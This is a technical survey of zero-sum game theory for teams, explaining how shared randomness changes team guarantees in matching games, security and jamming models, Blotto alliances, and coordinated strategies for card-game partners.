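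Everything depends on that saddle point, and one of Meshram's own examples lacks it. Leaving out the observations, which play little part, an opponent chooses left or right and two teammates each do the same. The table gives the cost to the team:

| Opponent | Both left | Left, right | Right, left | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 20 | 0 | 1 | 30 |
| Right | 20 | 1 | 0 | 30 |

If the teammates always choose different sides in a fixed order, the cost is at most 1. Private coins do not improve on this, because varying the order with them risks a cost of 20 or 30. With a shared coin, the teammates can pick one of the two orders at random and reduce the expected cost to 1/2. Meshram states that no equilibrium exists once the team has a shared coin, but the minimax theorem guarantees one. In equilibrium, the opponent tosses a fair coin, and no choice by the team then costs less than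 1/2 on average.

Signals about the state are a different matter, because they let members base their actions on facts they could not see. In the question game, a consultant who told both teammates both questions would let them win every time. In a numerical example of Meshram's, the state consists of two correlated random numbers and each teammate sees one. The best they can do alone is an expected cost of about −1.81. If a consultant tells both of them the average of the two numbers, each can work out the number they did not see, and the cost falls to −3.5. (Meshram's table gives −5.30, but a direct calculation shows that even a team that sees everything cannot get below −3.5.)

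Meshram claims that such a signal helps a team playing against another team, but proves only that it cannot hurt. Whether it strictly helps depends on the game. If the costs do not vary with the state, a signal about the state can help only if it can also serve as a hidden shared coin.

### Teams against teams

Extra information can hurt players in games that are not zero-sum. A lone decision maker can always ignore what she has learned, but in a game the other side knows that she has learned it and may act differently. *Zero-Sum Games Involving Teams Against Teams* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2022) gives an example in which two teams try to set their average action close to each other's average and to a hidden number x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A team's cost jumps to at least 2 if the other team's average equals x exactly. If nobody learns anything about x, both teams choose an average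 of 1/2 and each has an expected cost of 1/6. If everybody knows x, then in the only equilibrium in fixed rules, apart from inessential variations, both teams' averages equal x and each team has a cost of 2.

They prove that this cannot happen to a team in a zero-sum game, and first that such games have an equilibrium at all. Their theorem on existence covers two teams of any finite size whose members privately observe something related to a hidden state, and it needs several assumptions:

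- The members of each team share randomness, which is independent of the other team's.
- The sets of possible actions are compact, which finite sets always are.
- The cost is bounded and, for each state, varies continuously with the actions.
- Within each team, the observations and the state have a joint probability density relative to some distribution in which they are all independent.

The last assumption holds if there are finitely many states and observations. It rules out, for instance, two teammates observing exactly the same number from a continuous range. No such condition is needed between the two teams.

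In the proof, as in the matching game, shared randomness makes each team's set of strategies convex. The other assumptions make these sets compact and the expected cost continuous, so a minimax theorem that Ky Fan published in 1953 gives a saddle point. Without shared randomness, an equilibrium may not exist. *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games* therefore uses bounds to study opposed teams whose members randomise separately. It replaces each team with a virtual player who knows only what everyone knows and gives each member a rule for choosing action probabilities based on private observations. The expected costs that the virtual players can guarantee lie between the upper and lower values of the original game, and equal its value if it has one.

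Once an equilibrium exists in a zero-sum game between teams, extra information cannot hurt the team that receives it. The equilibrium cost is the best that either team can guarantee against the worst possible reply, and new information adds strategies without removing any, so the guarantee cannot get worse. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel characterise every change of information that favours a given team in all such games. The new situation is at least as good for the team exactly when blurring the team's own observations in the new situation gives the same result as blurring its opponents' observations in the old one. The change must therefore amount to giving the team information, taking information from its opponents, or both. Teammates may use shared randomness when they blur their observations. The equilibrium cost also changes only slightly if the probabilities of the observations change slightly,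 which is not true of games in general.

### Three teammates and three coins

The teams above either have a random source that every member sees or have none. *Dicey Games*, by Brice and colleagues, studies teams in which only some members share a source. Its version of the matching game has a third teammate, Claude, and the team wins if all four players say the same word. Each pair of teammates shares a random number between 0 and 1 that nobody else sees, which the paper calls a die. Ada and Bertrand share x, Bertrand and Claude share y, and Claude and Ada share z, so each teammate sees two of the three numbers.

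The team can easily guarantee 1/4. Ada and Bertrand use x as a common coin, and Claude uses one of his numbers as a private coin. It seems wasteful to ignore so much, but using all three numbers does not always help. If everyone says Heads when the sum of their two numbers is at most 1, the guarantee is still 1/4. (The paper gives 1/6 for this rule. But all three say Heads whenever no number exceeds 1/2, which has probability 1/8, and the cases with exactly one number above 1/2 add another 1/8. By symmetry, all three are equally likely to say Tails.)

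The best rule is for each player to say Heads if both of their numbers are at least some threshold a, and Tails otherwise. All three then say Heads if all three numbers are at least a, which has probability (1 − a)³. All three say Tails if everyone sees a number below a. One low number is not enough for this, because one player does not see it, but any two are. The probability that at least two numbers are low is 3a²(1 − a) + a³ = 3a² − 2a³. The opponent will choose whichever word is less likely, so the team makes the two equally likely:

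(1 − a)³ = 3a² − 2a³, or a³ − 3a + 1 = 0.

The solution between 0 and 1 is a ≈ 0.347, and the team wins with probability about 0.278.

| Who shares a source | Guarantee for a team of three |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/8 |
| One pair | 1/4 |
| Each pair separately | About 0.278 |
| All three | 1/2 |

With only one pair sharing, the three teammates agree on a word half the time. Under the threshold rule they agree about 56 percent of the time, split evenly between Heads and Tails. If each pair instead shared only one fair coin toss, and nobody had any other source of randomness, there would be eight equally likely outcomes, so every probability would be a multiple of 1/8. Since 3/8 is more than 0.278, the team could not do better than 1/4. The improvement needs coins that land one way about 35 percent of the time.

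### Why simple grids are enough

Proving that no other rule beats 0.278 is much harder, because a rule can divide the square of possible pairs of numbers in any way. Brice and colleagues show that the team can do just as well by splitting each number's range into two intervals and using only which interval the number falls in.

For any collective strategy, let f(x) be the probability that all three say Heads given the number x, and g(x) the probability that all three say Tails. The strategy's overall probabilities of these two outcomes are an average of the points (f(x), g(x)) in the plane. By a theorem of Carathéodory, this average is also a weighted average of just three of the points, so it lies in the triangle between them. Moving up and to the right from there makes both outcomes more likely and leads to an edge of the triangle, where each point is a weighted average of two corners.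 These corners correspond to two values of x, x₁ and x₂.

The team can now replace x by a biased coin that tells Ada and Bertrand to act as if the number were x₁ or x₂. Neither probability goes down. The team then does the same for y and for z, which preserves the earlier simplifications. After three steps, each player has only four cases to distinguish, which leaves 4,096 combinations of rules, plus three thresholds. A computer search through these found a maximum of 0.278.

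The general theorem covers any game between a team and one opponent, with any number of random sources, each seen by any group of members. If the opponent has k actions, the team has an optimal strategy that divides the range of each source into at most k intervals. When there is a single source and the whole team sees it, the team can therefore secure the exact coordinated value by choosing from a list of k joint actions with suitable probabilities. Random sampling gives much shorter lists, but with these the team secures the value only approximately.

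An optimal strategy always exists, although its thresholds can be irrational, as in the triangle. Brice and colleagues prove that the team can describe the thresholds exactly, as solutions of polynomial equations, using a number of bits at most exponential in the size of the game.

### How hard it is to use the coins well

Deciding whether a team with given sources can guarantee a given payoff takes at most an exponential amount of memory. In general, it is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, because a member who sees d sources, each cut into k intervals, must plan for kᵈ combinations.

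The hardness proof turns a logic puzzle into a game. The goal of the puzzle is to find rules that set certain variables to true or false so that a formula always holds, where each rule can depend only on its own list of other variables. In the game, one group of teammates sets those other variables by tossing coins. Each remaining teammate sees the coins on one rule's list and sets that rule's variable. The opponent can either bet that one of the coins is biased or challenge one clause of the formula. The team can guarantee a payoff of 1 exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

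If each member sees only a few sources, the problem is easier but still at least as hard as deciding whether polynomial inequalities have a solution in real numbers. This is true even for two teammates who each have only a private coin. In the game used to prove this, some of the opponent's actions lower the teammates' payoff unless both use the same probabilities, and the others each test one inequality. Two teammates who share their only source can find their best strategy by linear programming, so in this case the difficulty comes entirely from the coins being separate. Brice and colleagues also let the team choose who sees each source, with a limit on the number of people per source, and the bounds on the difficulty are the same.

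### Larger teams that share in pairs

With four teammates, each of the six pairs shares a source. The team does best to split into two pairs, each using its own source as a fair coin, and the other four sources go unused. The probability that both pairs say the opponent's word is then 1/4, not far below the 0.278 that three teammates can guarantee. With five teammates, the best arrangement is one pair with a fair coin and one group of three with the threshold rule, and the guarantee falls to 0.139.

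Brice and colleagues conjecture that this pattern continues. Teams with an even number of members should split into pairs, and teams with an odd number into pairs and one group of three. They have verified the conjecture for teams of up to seven:

| Members | Private coins only | Each pair shares a source | Everyone shares one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.278 | 1/2 |
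| 4 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.139 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 7 | 1/128 | 0.070 | 1/2 |

If the conjecture holds, sources shared in pairs roughly halve a large team's disadvantage on a logarithmic scale, but the team's guarantee still shrinks towards zero. Most of these sources are also unnecessary. A team of seven has 21 pairs, and its best strategy uses the sources of only five.

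## Security models since 2000: When coordination helps attackers

Sharing a secret random outcome can make two attackers far more dangerous or no more dangerous at all, depending on what an attack needs to succeed. Suppose each attacker chooses one of m sites without seeing the other's choice, while a defender guards one site. The attackers are the team and the defender is their opponent.

### Two attackers, m sites and one guard

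Suppose first that the attackers win only if both hit the same site while the defender is elsewhere. With shared randomness, they can both attack one site chosen uniformly at random from the m sites. They then win with probability 1 − 1/m, which is 0.9 for ten sites. The defender can prevent them from doing better by guarding a site chosen uniformly at random.

With private randomness, the two attackers can never guarantee a winning probability above 1/4, however many sites there are. Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the probabilities with which they choose site i, and let zᵢ be the square root of pᵢqᵢ, so they meet at site i with probability zᵢ². The defender guards the site where they are most likely to meet; let M be the value of z there. The attackers then win with probability equal to the sum of zᵢ² over the other sites.

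The square root of pᵢqᵢ is at most the average of pᵢ and qᵢ, and these averages add up to 1 over all sites. The zᵢ therefore add up to at most 1, and without M they add up to at most 1 − M. None of them exceeds M, so each zᵢ² is at most M × zᵢ. Hence

sum of the other zᵢ² ≤ M × (sum of the other zᵢ) ≤ M(1 − M) ≤ 1/4.

The attackers reach 1/4 by agreeing on two sites, which the defender may know, and each tossing a private fair coin to choose between them. With only two sites to begin with, this is the matching game, and the opponent's word is the site he leaves open. Spreading out over more sites makes things worse, because the attackers then seldom meet. If each chooses uniformly among ten sites, they win only 9 percent of the time. The gain from shared randomness is therefore 1/4 with two sites and 0.65 with ten, and it approaches 3/4 as the number of sites grows. (If k attackers must all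 meet, a similar argument limits them to 1/2ᵏ without shared randomness, while the coordinated value stays at 1 − 1/m.)

Now suppose the attackers need only one successful hit. If they agree to go to different sites, they always win, because the defender can stop only one of them. They need no randomness, and knowing their plan doesn't help the defender.

If every hit counts separately, the attackers want as many hits as possible. When they choose site i with probabilities pᵢ and qᵢ, a defender at that site leaves an expected 2 − pᵢ − qᵢ hits. This number depends only on each attacker's own probabilities, as in any game with additive payoffs. Attackers who each choose a site uniformly, with private randomness, guarantee 2 − 2/m hits on average, and no joint strategy guarantees more.

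A shared coin can still change the distribution of hits. With ten sites, attackers who always go to the same site score two hits 90 percent of the time and none otherwise. Attackers who always go to different sites score two hits 80 percent of the time and one otherwise. Both pairs average 1.8 hits. If the defender can absorb one hit but not two, the attackers need both to get through, whether at the same site or at different ones, so they do best by going together.

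| What the attackers need, with ten sites | Private randomness | Shared randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Both hit the same unguarded site | 0.25 | 0.9 |
| Both get through, at any sites | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| At least one gets through | 1 | 1 |
| As many hits as possible | 1.8 hits | 1.8 hits |

The number of attackers is the same in every row. Shared randomness is worth most when the attackers' actions must match and still be hard to predict, but it can also help attackers who must avoid each other. If the defender guards two of three sites and one hit is enough, the attackers win when at least one of them chooses the unguarded site. This is the two-guard, three-door problem with the roles exchanged, so the attackers win with probability 0.667 if they share randomness and 0.618 if they don't.

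### Two guards and one attacker

The same reasoning applies to defenders. Suppose two guards each choose one of m sites to protect, and an attacker picks one as his target. If stopping him takes both guards, they are playing the matching game with m words, so shared randomness makes them m times as likely to succeed.

If one guard is enough to protect a site and the number of sites is even, the two guards can each choose at random from a different half of the sites. Every site then has a guard with probability 2/m, the most any joint strategy can guarantee, so shared randomness gives no advantage. With three doors, the guards do worse without shared randomness only because they cannot split the doors evenly.

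Most security models assume that the guards can coordinate. In a *Stackelberg security game*, the defender announces how likely each target is to have a guard, and the attackers study these probabilities before they choose a target. The probabilities can usually be any numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to the number of guards. Some combinations, such as 2/3 for each of the three doors, cannot be achieved by two guards randomising separately. To achieve them, somebody has to draw the whole duty roster at random and tell each guard where to go.

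Organisations that guard the same targets may want different guard schedules. Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge, in *Stackelberg Security Games with Multiple Uncoordinated Defenders*, study agencies that value the targets differently, such as countries policing international waters. Mutzari, Gan and Kraus, in *Coalition Formation in Multi-defender Security Games*, ask which of these defenders would join forces. Shared randomness does not settle that question, because the defenders do not have a common payoff.

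### Poachers who split the proceeds

Colluding attackers need not share a payoff from the start either. In *A Game Theoretic Approach on Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries*, Gholami, Wilder and colleagues (2016) model two poachers who hunt in separate parts of a park. Each chooses a target in his own part after learning how likely the defender is to guard each one. He can keep what he gets or collude with the other poacher. If they collude, they still hunt separately, but they split everything equally and receive a bonus ε for each attack that meets no guard. The game is zero-sum, so the bonus comes out of the defender's payoff. Real poachers might earn such a bonus by sharing storage, transport and access to buyers.

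"Coordination" here means shared payoffs plus a bonus. The poachers do not need to match their choices, and they already know the defender's probabilities when they choose, so a shared coin would not help them. If collusion does not change their targets, it lowers the defender's payoff by at most 2ε.

The defender can often prevent collusion by treating the poachers unequally, because both must agree to it. Suppose the bonus ε is 1, and one poacher can earn 3 alone and the other 1. Together they can earn at most 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, or 3 each, so the better-placed poacher gains nothing by sharing. A difference of 2ε between their separate earnings is always enough to prevent collusion. A smaller difference is enough if the targets are often guarded, because the poachers then collect the bonus less often.

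Gholami and colleagues tested this with ε = 1 on two maps of animal density. In theory, differences of 0.9 and 0.8 were enough to break up the collusion, and the defender's loss was lowest at a difference of 1.5. They then recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play the poachers. Each player set a snare in one of nine cells and decided whether to collude with a stranger in the other half of the park.

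Players with the better half colluded less as the difference grew, whereas the theory predicts that they would all stop at the same point. Players with the worse half mostly wanted to collude whatever the difference. The defender's average loss was lowest at a larger difference than the theory recommends, so a defender who expects rational poachers would favour one of them too little. In a companion paper, *Toward Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Gholami, Wilder and colleagues (2016) suggest that aversion to inequality may play a part. They also describe a model by Guo and colleagues with another kind of coordination, in which attackers use a communication network to combine their skills and carry out more attacks.

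### Jammers that send the same noise

Jammers can gain from a shared random source in the same sense as players in the matching game. *Gaussian Sensor Networks with Adversarial Nodes* (Akyol, Rose and Başar, 2013) considers a group of sensors that all measure the same changing quantity, with some error, and radio their readings to a receiver. An attacker has captured some of the sensors. The receiver knows which ones but cannot ignore them, because the radio channel adds all the signals together.

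Captured sensors measure the quantity too, so they could transmit its negative and cancel part of the honest signals. To prevent this, the honest sensors and the receiver share a secret coin flip for each transmission. On tails, every honest sensor reverses the sign of its signal, and the receiver reverses it back. This resembles the secret bit flips that defeat a single jammer on the adder channel. The attacker can no longer tell which signal would cancel the honest ones, and the best the captured sensors can do is transmit random noise.

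Captured sensors do much better if they all transmit the *same* noise. If each of K sensors has power P, the average square of its signal, identical signals add up to K times the amplitude and therefore K²P of power. Independent noises partly cancel, so their combined power is only KP. Five captured sensors thus produce 25P with a shared source of noise and 5P without one.

How much this hurts the receiver depends on the honest sensors. Suppose there are ten, and the quantity, the measurement errors, the channel's own noise and every sensor's power all have size 1. If the receiver learned nothing, its mean squared error would be 1.

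| What the five captured sensors transmit | Receiver's error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 |
| Separate noise | 0.18 |
| The same noise | 0.38 |

Without a shared source, the captured sensors can do slightly better than using separate noise, because their readings are related. If each one transmits its own reading, it helps the receiver when the secret coin shows heads but does more harm when the coin shows tails, and the average error is 0.24. A shared source is still valuable to them.

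Akyol and colleagues also conclude that if the honest sensors have no secret coin, the captured ones need no shared noise and should transmit the negative of their readings. In the example, this gives an error of 0.40. But if each captured sensor uses half its power for the negative reading and half for noise that all five share, the error rises to 0.49, so the shared noise still helps the attackers, though less than before.

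Four years later, *Optimal Communication Strategies in Networked Cyber-Physical Systems with Adversarial Elements* (Akyol, Rose and colleagues, 2017) let only some sensors on each side share a source of randomness. If three of the five captured sensors share one, the noise has power (3² + 2)P = 11P. Honest sensors that don't see the secret coin stay silent if enough of the others see it. Otherwise, all the honest sensors transmit without using the coin.

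The 2017 paper also lets the attackers divide a fixed total power among their sensors. Akyol and colleagues conclude that they should give it all to the sensor with the best connection, which would make a shared source redundant. This is right when the sensors transmit separate noises, because the powers add up. But five equally well-connected sensors that transmit the same noise, each with a fifth of the power, deliver five times as much noise power to the receiver as one sensor with all of it.

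### Allies on separate fronts

Economists have studied alliances with the Colonel Blotto game, in which two sides divide their forces among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2008) models one player fighting two such games at once, against separate opponents. Before the fighting, one opponent may give some of its forces to the other. Each opponent still cares only about its own battlefields, so coordination here means transferring forces without sharing payoffs or random signals.

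Surprisingly, a gift can benefit the giver. Shah and Marden (2023), in *Battlefield Transfers in Coalitional Blotto Games*, give an example with a common opponent whose force is 1. Ally 1 has a force of 0.6 and battlefields worth 1.2 in total, while ally 2 has a force of 1 and battlefields worth 1. Their formulas give the following results if ally 2 sends 0.1 of its force to ally 1:

| | Ally 1 wins | Ally 2 wins | Opponent wins |
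|---|---|---|---|
| No gift | 0.424 | 0.924 | 0.851 |
| Gift, opponent responds | 0.483 | 0.927 | 0.789 |
| Gift, opponent cannot respond | 0.495 | 0.916 | 0.789 |

Ally 2 gains from its gift because the opponent moves forces to the front against the strengthened ally 1. If the opponent had to keep its original division of forces, ally 2 would lose by giving. Kovenock and Roberson prove that in this case no gift can benefit both allies, since a player facing a fixed force never does better with less of its own. They suggest that American aid to the Soviet Union in the Second World War may have worked this way, by drawing German forces to the eastern front.

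The gift lowers the opponent's winnings by about 7 percent. Allies who cared only about their total winnings could do more by dividing their combined force of 1.6 in proportion to the value of their battlefields, which would reduce the opponent's winnings to 0.688. Ally 2 would have to send 0.27, and it may have no reason to do so if it cannot claim a share of ally 1's winnings.

If the values of the two sets of battlefields are swapped, every gift of forces leaves one ally worse off. Shah and Marden prove that if the allies can also hand over battlefields, a trade that helps both exists in almost every game. When part of a gift is lost in transit, there are fewer opportunities for both allies to gain. *Inefficient Alliance Formation in Coalitional Blotto Games* (Shah, Paarporn and Marden, 2024) shows that gifts still help both allies in some games, however small the fraction that arrives.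 In the example with battlefields worth 1.2 and 1, the paper's condition requires more than 81 percent of the gift to arrive.

None of this comes from shared randomness. The allies fight on separate battlefields and their actions don't need to match, so once they have fixed their budgets and the opponent has divided its forces, a shared coin would not change either ally's expected winnings.

### Teams in the laboratory

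Evidence on how real teams play zero-sum games is limited. Okano (2008), in *Minimax Play by Teams*, had students in Tokyo play a game devised by Barry O'Neill, in which each side chooses red, brown, purple or green. Player A wins if both choose green, or if they choose two different colours and neither is green. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose green 40 percent of the time and each other colour 20 percent, and player A wins 40 percent of rounds.

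Okano compared 36 individuals with 36 teams of two, each playing a fixed opponent of the same kind, and analysed 132 rounds per match. Both groups came close to the equilibrium overall, with player A winning 39 percent of rounds between individuals and 41 percent between teams. Teams were closer to it when each team and individual was examined separately. Three teams and eight individuals had colour frequencies that differed significantly from the equilibrium, while chance alone would produce about two in each group. A test of whether green won as often as the other colours gave the same counts.

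Individuals playing as player B tended to lose repeatedly with green, apparently because they overrated it, but teams did not. Teams were no better, however, at making their choices independent from round to round. Five teams and three individuals showed significant patterns, mostly because they repeated the same choice too often.

The experiment compares pairs with individuals. Teammates sat at the same computer, talked freely and entered a single choice, so their choices always matched and they had no use for a shared coin. To measure how much shared randomness helps real people, an experimenter would have to put teammates at separate computers, have them play something like the matching game, and show a hidden common signal to only some of the pairs.

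## 2017 to 2026: Computing coordinated strategies for card partners

Two bridge defenders have a harder task than teammates who share a computer, because each holds cards the other cannot see, they act in turn, and the rules forbid them to talk. Two poker players who secretly collude at the same table are in the same position. Each partner needs a plan that gives a choice for every combination of their own cards and what they have seen happen at the table. Since 2017, computer scientists have studied how to compute the best plans for partners, and how much partners gain by drawing their plans jointly at random.

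Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, distinguish three levels of coordination. With *no coordination*, each partner randomises separately, and the team gets its independent value. With a *joint plan*, the partners randomly choose one complete plan for the team before the game, then each play their part without communicating. This gives the team its coordinated value. With *communication during play*, they also share what they see, as if an adviser who knew both hands told each of them what to do. Each level allows every strategy of the level below, so the team's value never falls from one level to the next.

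Silent partners can still share information through their play. For example, they can agree that a bet means a strong hand, but the opponent sees the bet too.

### Drawing the whole plan at once

In 2018 Farina, Celli and colleagues gave a turn-based example of how a joint plan can help partners in *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games*. It is the matching game with a prize of 2, except that the players move one after another. The partners see no earlier moves, so they still average 1 with a shared coin tossed beforehand, and 1/2 if each tosses a private coin on their turn.

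Hidden cards give partners another reason to draw their plan as a whole, because an action can also be a signal. In the signalling game, player 1 makes a public announcement to help player 2, but not the opponent, guess a hidden bit. The team's plan consists of four decisions, which are what player 1 announces for 0 and for 1, and what player 2 guesses after hearing 0 and after hearing 1. The partners do best by tossing a coin between the honest plan and the one that reverses all four decisions. If they drew each decision separately, with the same frequencies, player 2 would be right only half the time.

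However, only one partner's decisions have to be drawn all at once. If the partners draw a complete plan for player 1 before the game, player 2 knows how player 1 will act with every hand and, by Kuhn's theorem, can randomize privately at each turn without losing anything. Farina and colleagues used this to build an equivalent two-player game, in which the team first picks a plan for player 1, unseen by the opponent, and then plays on as player 2. The difficulty is the number of plans. In a simple three-player poker game with 12 cards, each player can face 48 situations with two options each. That gives about 280 trillion (2⁴⁸) plans, although many of them differ only in situations that the plan itself rules out.

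### Why even the best reply is hard to find

Celli and Gatti's algorithm avoids listing all the joint plans. It starts with one plan on its list. In each round, it finds the best mixture of the plans on the list, the opponent's best strategy against that list, and the joint plan that does best against that strategy. It adds this plan to the list, or stops if the plan is already there. In that case, no joint plan can do better than the current value against the opponent's strategy, so the mixture is optimal. Celli and Gatti prove that the partners never need to mix more plans than the opponent has sequences of moves.

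In a game where everyone acts once, finding the best reply to a known strategy only requires looking through a table. Hidden information can make this very hard, as a game adapted from their proof shows. Chance picks a condition, such as "x is true or y is false", from a list and shows it only to player 1, who names one of its variables. Player 2 hears the variable but not the condition, and answers "true" or "false". The team wins if the answer makes the condition hold.

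Player 2's plan assigns a truth value to every variable, and player 1 can win whenever this assignment satisfies the condition. The team's best chance of winning is therefore the largest fraction of the conditions that a single assignment can satisfy. Computing this fraction is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing an approximation within any factor better than 7/8. When h such puzzles follow one another, the limit falls to (7/8)ʰ.

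If player 1 could tell player 2 the condition, the puzzle would be trivial. The more partners can share during play, the easier their best strategy is to compute. Celli and Gatti prove that, in general, a team that communicates during play is effectively one player who remembers everything, so a linear program can find its best strategy in polynomial time.

Farina and colleagues proposed another algorithm, fictitious team-play. The team and the opponent take turns finding a best reply to each other's average strategy so far, and these averages converge to an optimal pair of strategies. The algorithm can stop searching for the team's best reply after a few seconds and use the best plan found by then.

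### What a joint plan is worth in simple poker

They tested this on three-player versions of two small poker games. In Kuhn poker, each player puts one chip in the pot and gets one card. A player may bet one more chip, the others fold or call, and the highest card among the remaining players wins. Leduc poker has three suits, a shared face-up card, and two rounds of betting. Two players collude against the third, and the team's payoff is their combined winnings.

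In Kuhn poker with seven cards, Celli and Gatti's algorithm took 2 hours and 50 minutes. Fictitious team-play took 24 minutes to reduce its error to half a percent of the range of payoffs. That range is six chips, so the error was 0.03 chips, about as much as the whole team stands to win. In Leduc poker with nine cards, Celli and Gatti's algorithm ran out of memory, and fictitious team-play was far from finished. With the opponent acting last, the team's strategy earned 0.15 chips a hand against the opponent's average strategy, but could lose up to 0.04 chips a hand in the worst case.

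The next table compares joint plans with separate randomisation in Kuhn poker when the opponent acts second. The first payoff column gives the best guarantee that the solver BARON found for partners who randomise separately. The second gives the guarantee of the team's joint strategy, except for four cards, where it gives the exact coordinated value from a later paper.

| Cards | Separate randomisation, chips per hand | Joint plan, chips per hand |
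|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0237 | 0.0265 |
| 5 | 0.0116 | 0.0137 |
| 6 | 0.0207 | 0.0262 |
| 7 | 0.0198 | 0.0271 |

The differences are small, at most 0.0073 chips a hand. Farina and colleagues report larger differences because they credit the joint plan with 0.0335 chips in the four-card game, which is more than the coordinated value and so more than the team can guarantee.

These gains are far below the worst case, which Celli and Gatti express in terms of L, the number of possible endings of a game. Once payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a joint plan can be worth L/4 times as much as separate randomisation, and communication √L times as much as a joint plan. The extreme examples are matching games, including one in which a teammate sees the opponent's move and reports it. In a three-player matching game with seven words, which has 343 endings, a joint plan is worth seven times as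 much as separate randomisation. Kuhn poker with four cards has a similar number of endings, 312, but the team's payoff runs from −4 to 2, so after rescaling a joint plan is worth at most 1.001 times as much as separate randomisation.

Communication during play has been compared with joint plans only in random games. Celli and Gatti generated turn-based games with two options at each decision and payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With three players and 2,048 endings, communication was on average worth less than twice as much as a joint plan, while the worst-case ratio is above 45. Random payoffs are a mild test here for the same reason as in games where everyone acts once.

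### Two or three plans are often enough

In *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies…* (2020), Farina, Celli and colleagues examined how many plans the partners need by limiting the team to one, two or three and comparing the results with the coordinated value. In each plan, one partner's choices are fixed and the other may toss private coins. With two plans, the partners need just one shared toss of a suitably biased coin.

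The table gives the team's value when the opponent acts second. Besides poker, it includes liar's dice, in which players make increasingly high claims about hidden dice, and Goofspiel, in which players bid cards to win prizes.

| Game | One plan | Two plans | Three plans | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 4 cards | 0.0018 | 0.0246 | 0.0265 | 0.0265 |
| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 0.0128 | 0.0367 | 0.0376 | 0.0380 |
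| Goofspiel, 3 ranks | 0.2389 | 0.2534 | 0.2534 | 0.2534 |
| Liar's dice, 3 faces | 0.2099 | 0.2554 | 0.2562 | 0.2562 |
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks, 1 raise | 0.2107 | 0.2863 | 0.3143 | 0.3450 |
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, 2 raises | 0.2101 | 0.9222 | 0.9695 | 0.9709 |

In the last game, a single shared coin toss secures 95 percent of the coordinated value. The column for one plan does not show the independent value, because under one plan one partner cannot randomise. In the four-card game, one plan is worth 0.0018, but partners who both toss private coins can guarantee at least 0.0237. Most of the increase between the first two columns in that row therefore comes from letting both partners randomise, which does not require a shared coin. The paper has no independent values for Leduc poker, so it is unclear how much of the much larger increase there is due to coordination.

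The team's coordinated value also depends on when the opponent acts. In Kuhn poker with 12 cards, it is 0.0664 if the opponent acts first, 0.0380 if second and −0.0140 if last. When the opponent acts last and sees what both teammates do, the team loses on average even with an optimal joint plan.

The paper also identifies games in which the coordinated value is easy to compute. Roughly, whenever the partners learn something new, at least one must be able to work out what the other has learned. Goofspiel meets this condition, but the poker games and liar's dice do not. For other games, the 2020 paper speeds up the search for new plans. Its method took 17 seconds on the 12-card game, while Celli and Gatti's algorithm did not finish that game in six hours.

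### A coordinator who sees only the table

Carminati and colleagues use a coordinator who makes all the team's decisions without seeing the partners' cards, rather than searching for plans one by one. Normally, a coordinator sees these cards and has to forget each partner's before deciding for the other.

In poker, the imaginary coordinator sees every bet but no hidden cards. When it is a partner's turn, she gives an instruction for every hand that partner might hold, such as "bet with a king, otherwise check". The partner follows the part that applies. If the partner checks, the coordinator rules out the king and takes this into account in her next instructions.

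In the signalling game, the coordinator tells player 1 to announce either the true bit or its opposite, with equal probability. When she hears the announcement, she can work out the hidden bit and tell player 2 what to guess. The opponent hears the announcement but not her instruction to player 1, so learns nothing about the bit.

At a real table, the partners can carry out the coordinator's strategy themselves. Before the game, they draw all of her random choices together. She uses only information that both partners have, so each can work out her next instruction without communicating. Because she never learns anything private, she never has to forget anything, so Kuhn's theorem applies and she can randomise one instruction at a time. The team and its opponent become two players with perfect recall, and any standard method for two-player poker can solve their game.

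The drawback is that the coordinator has many instructions to choose from. At the first bet in a 12-card Kuhn game, the partner who bets has two options, but the coordinator has 2¹², or 4,096, because each instruction must specify an action for every card the partner might hold. If the new game also kept a separate record of every sequence of instructions, it could have as many as b^(2kd+d) positions, where b is the largest number of options at any decision, d is the length of the game, and k measures how much the partners' information differs. At each point in the game, what the partners know in common leaves some number of private situations in which either of them might be or might last have had to act. The largest such number is k. In Kuhn poker with r cards, k is 2r, because each of the two partners might hold any card.

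Carminati and colleagues reduce the size by merging positions. What the coordinator should do next depends on which situations are still possible, not on the instructions that led there. They call the resulting network the *team belief DAG* (a DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a network of one-way links without loops). For each team, its number of links is at most

|H| × (b + 1)^(k + 1),

where |H| is the number of positions in the original game. The base is b + 1 because, for each of the k private situations, either the team's plan never leads there or it picks one of b options. The length of the game no longer appears in the exponent. If the partners always have the same information, k is 1 and the network stays small. In Texas hold'em a player can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards, so k can reach 2,652 for two partners, and the bound is then useless.

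Under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption in complexity theory, any method for finding a team's best strategy must take time exponential in k in some games, even without an opponent.

Experiments show the same dependence on k. Carminati and colleagues solved the network using counterfactual regret minimisation, in which each side repeatedly shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better in earlier iterations. They compared it with a refined version of Farina and colleagues' 2020 algorithm, which builds up a list of plans. In each game below, two partners face an opponent who acts last. The times include setup and run until the error is at most 0.001.

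| Game | Positions | k | Team belief DAG | List of plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, up to 5 bets a round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 29 seconds | Over 6 hours |
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks, 1 bet a round | 12,688 | 6 | 0.5 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Liar's dice, 4 faces | 524,225 | 8 | 86 seconds | 3 hours 19 minutes |
| Kuhn poker, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 71 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
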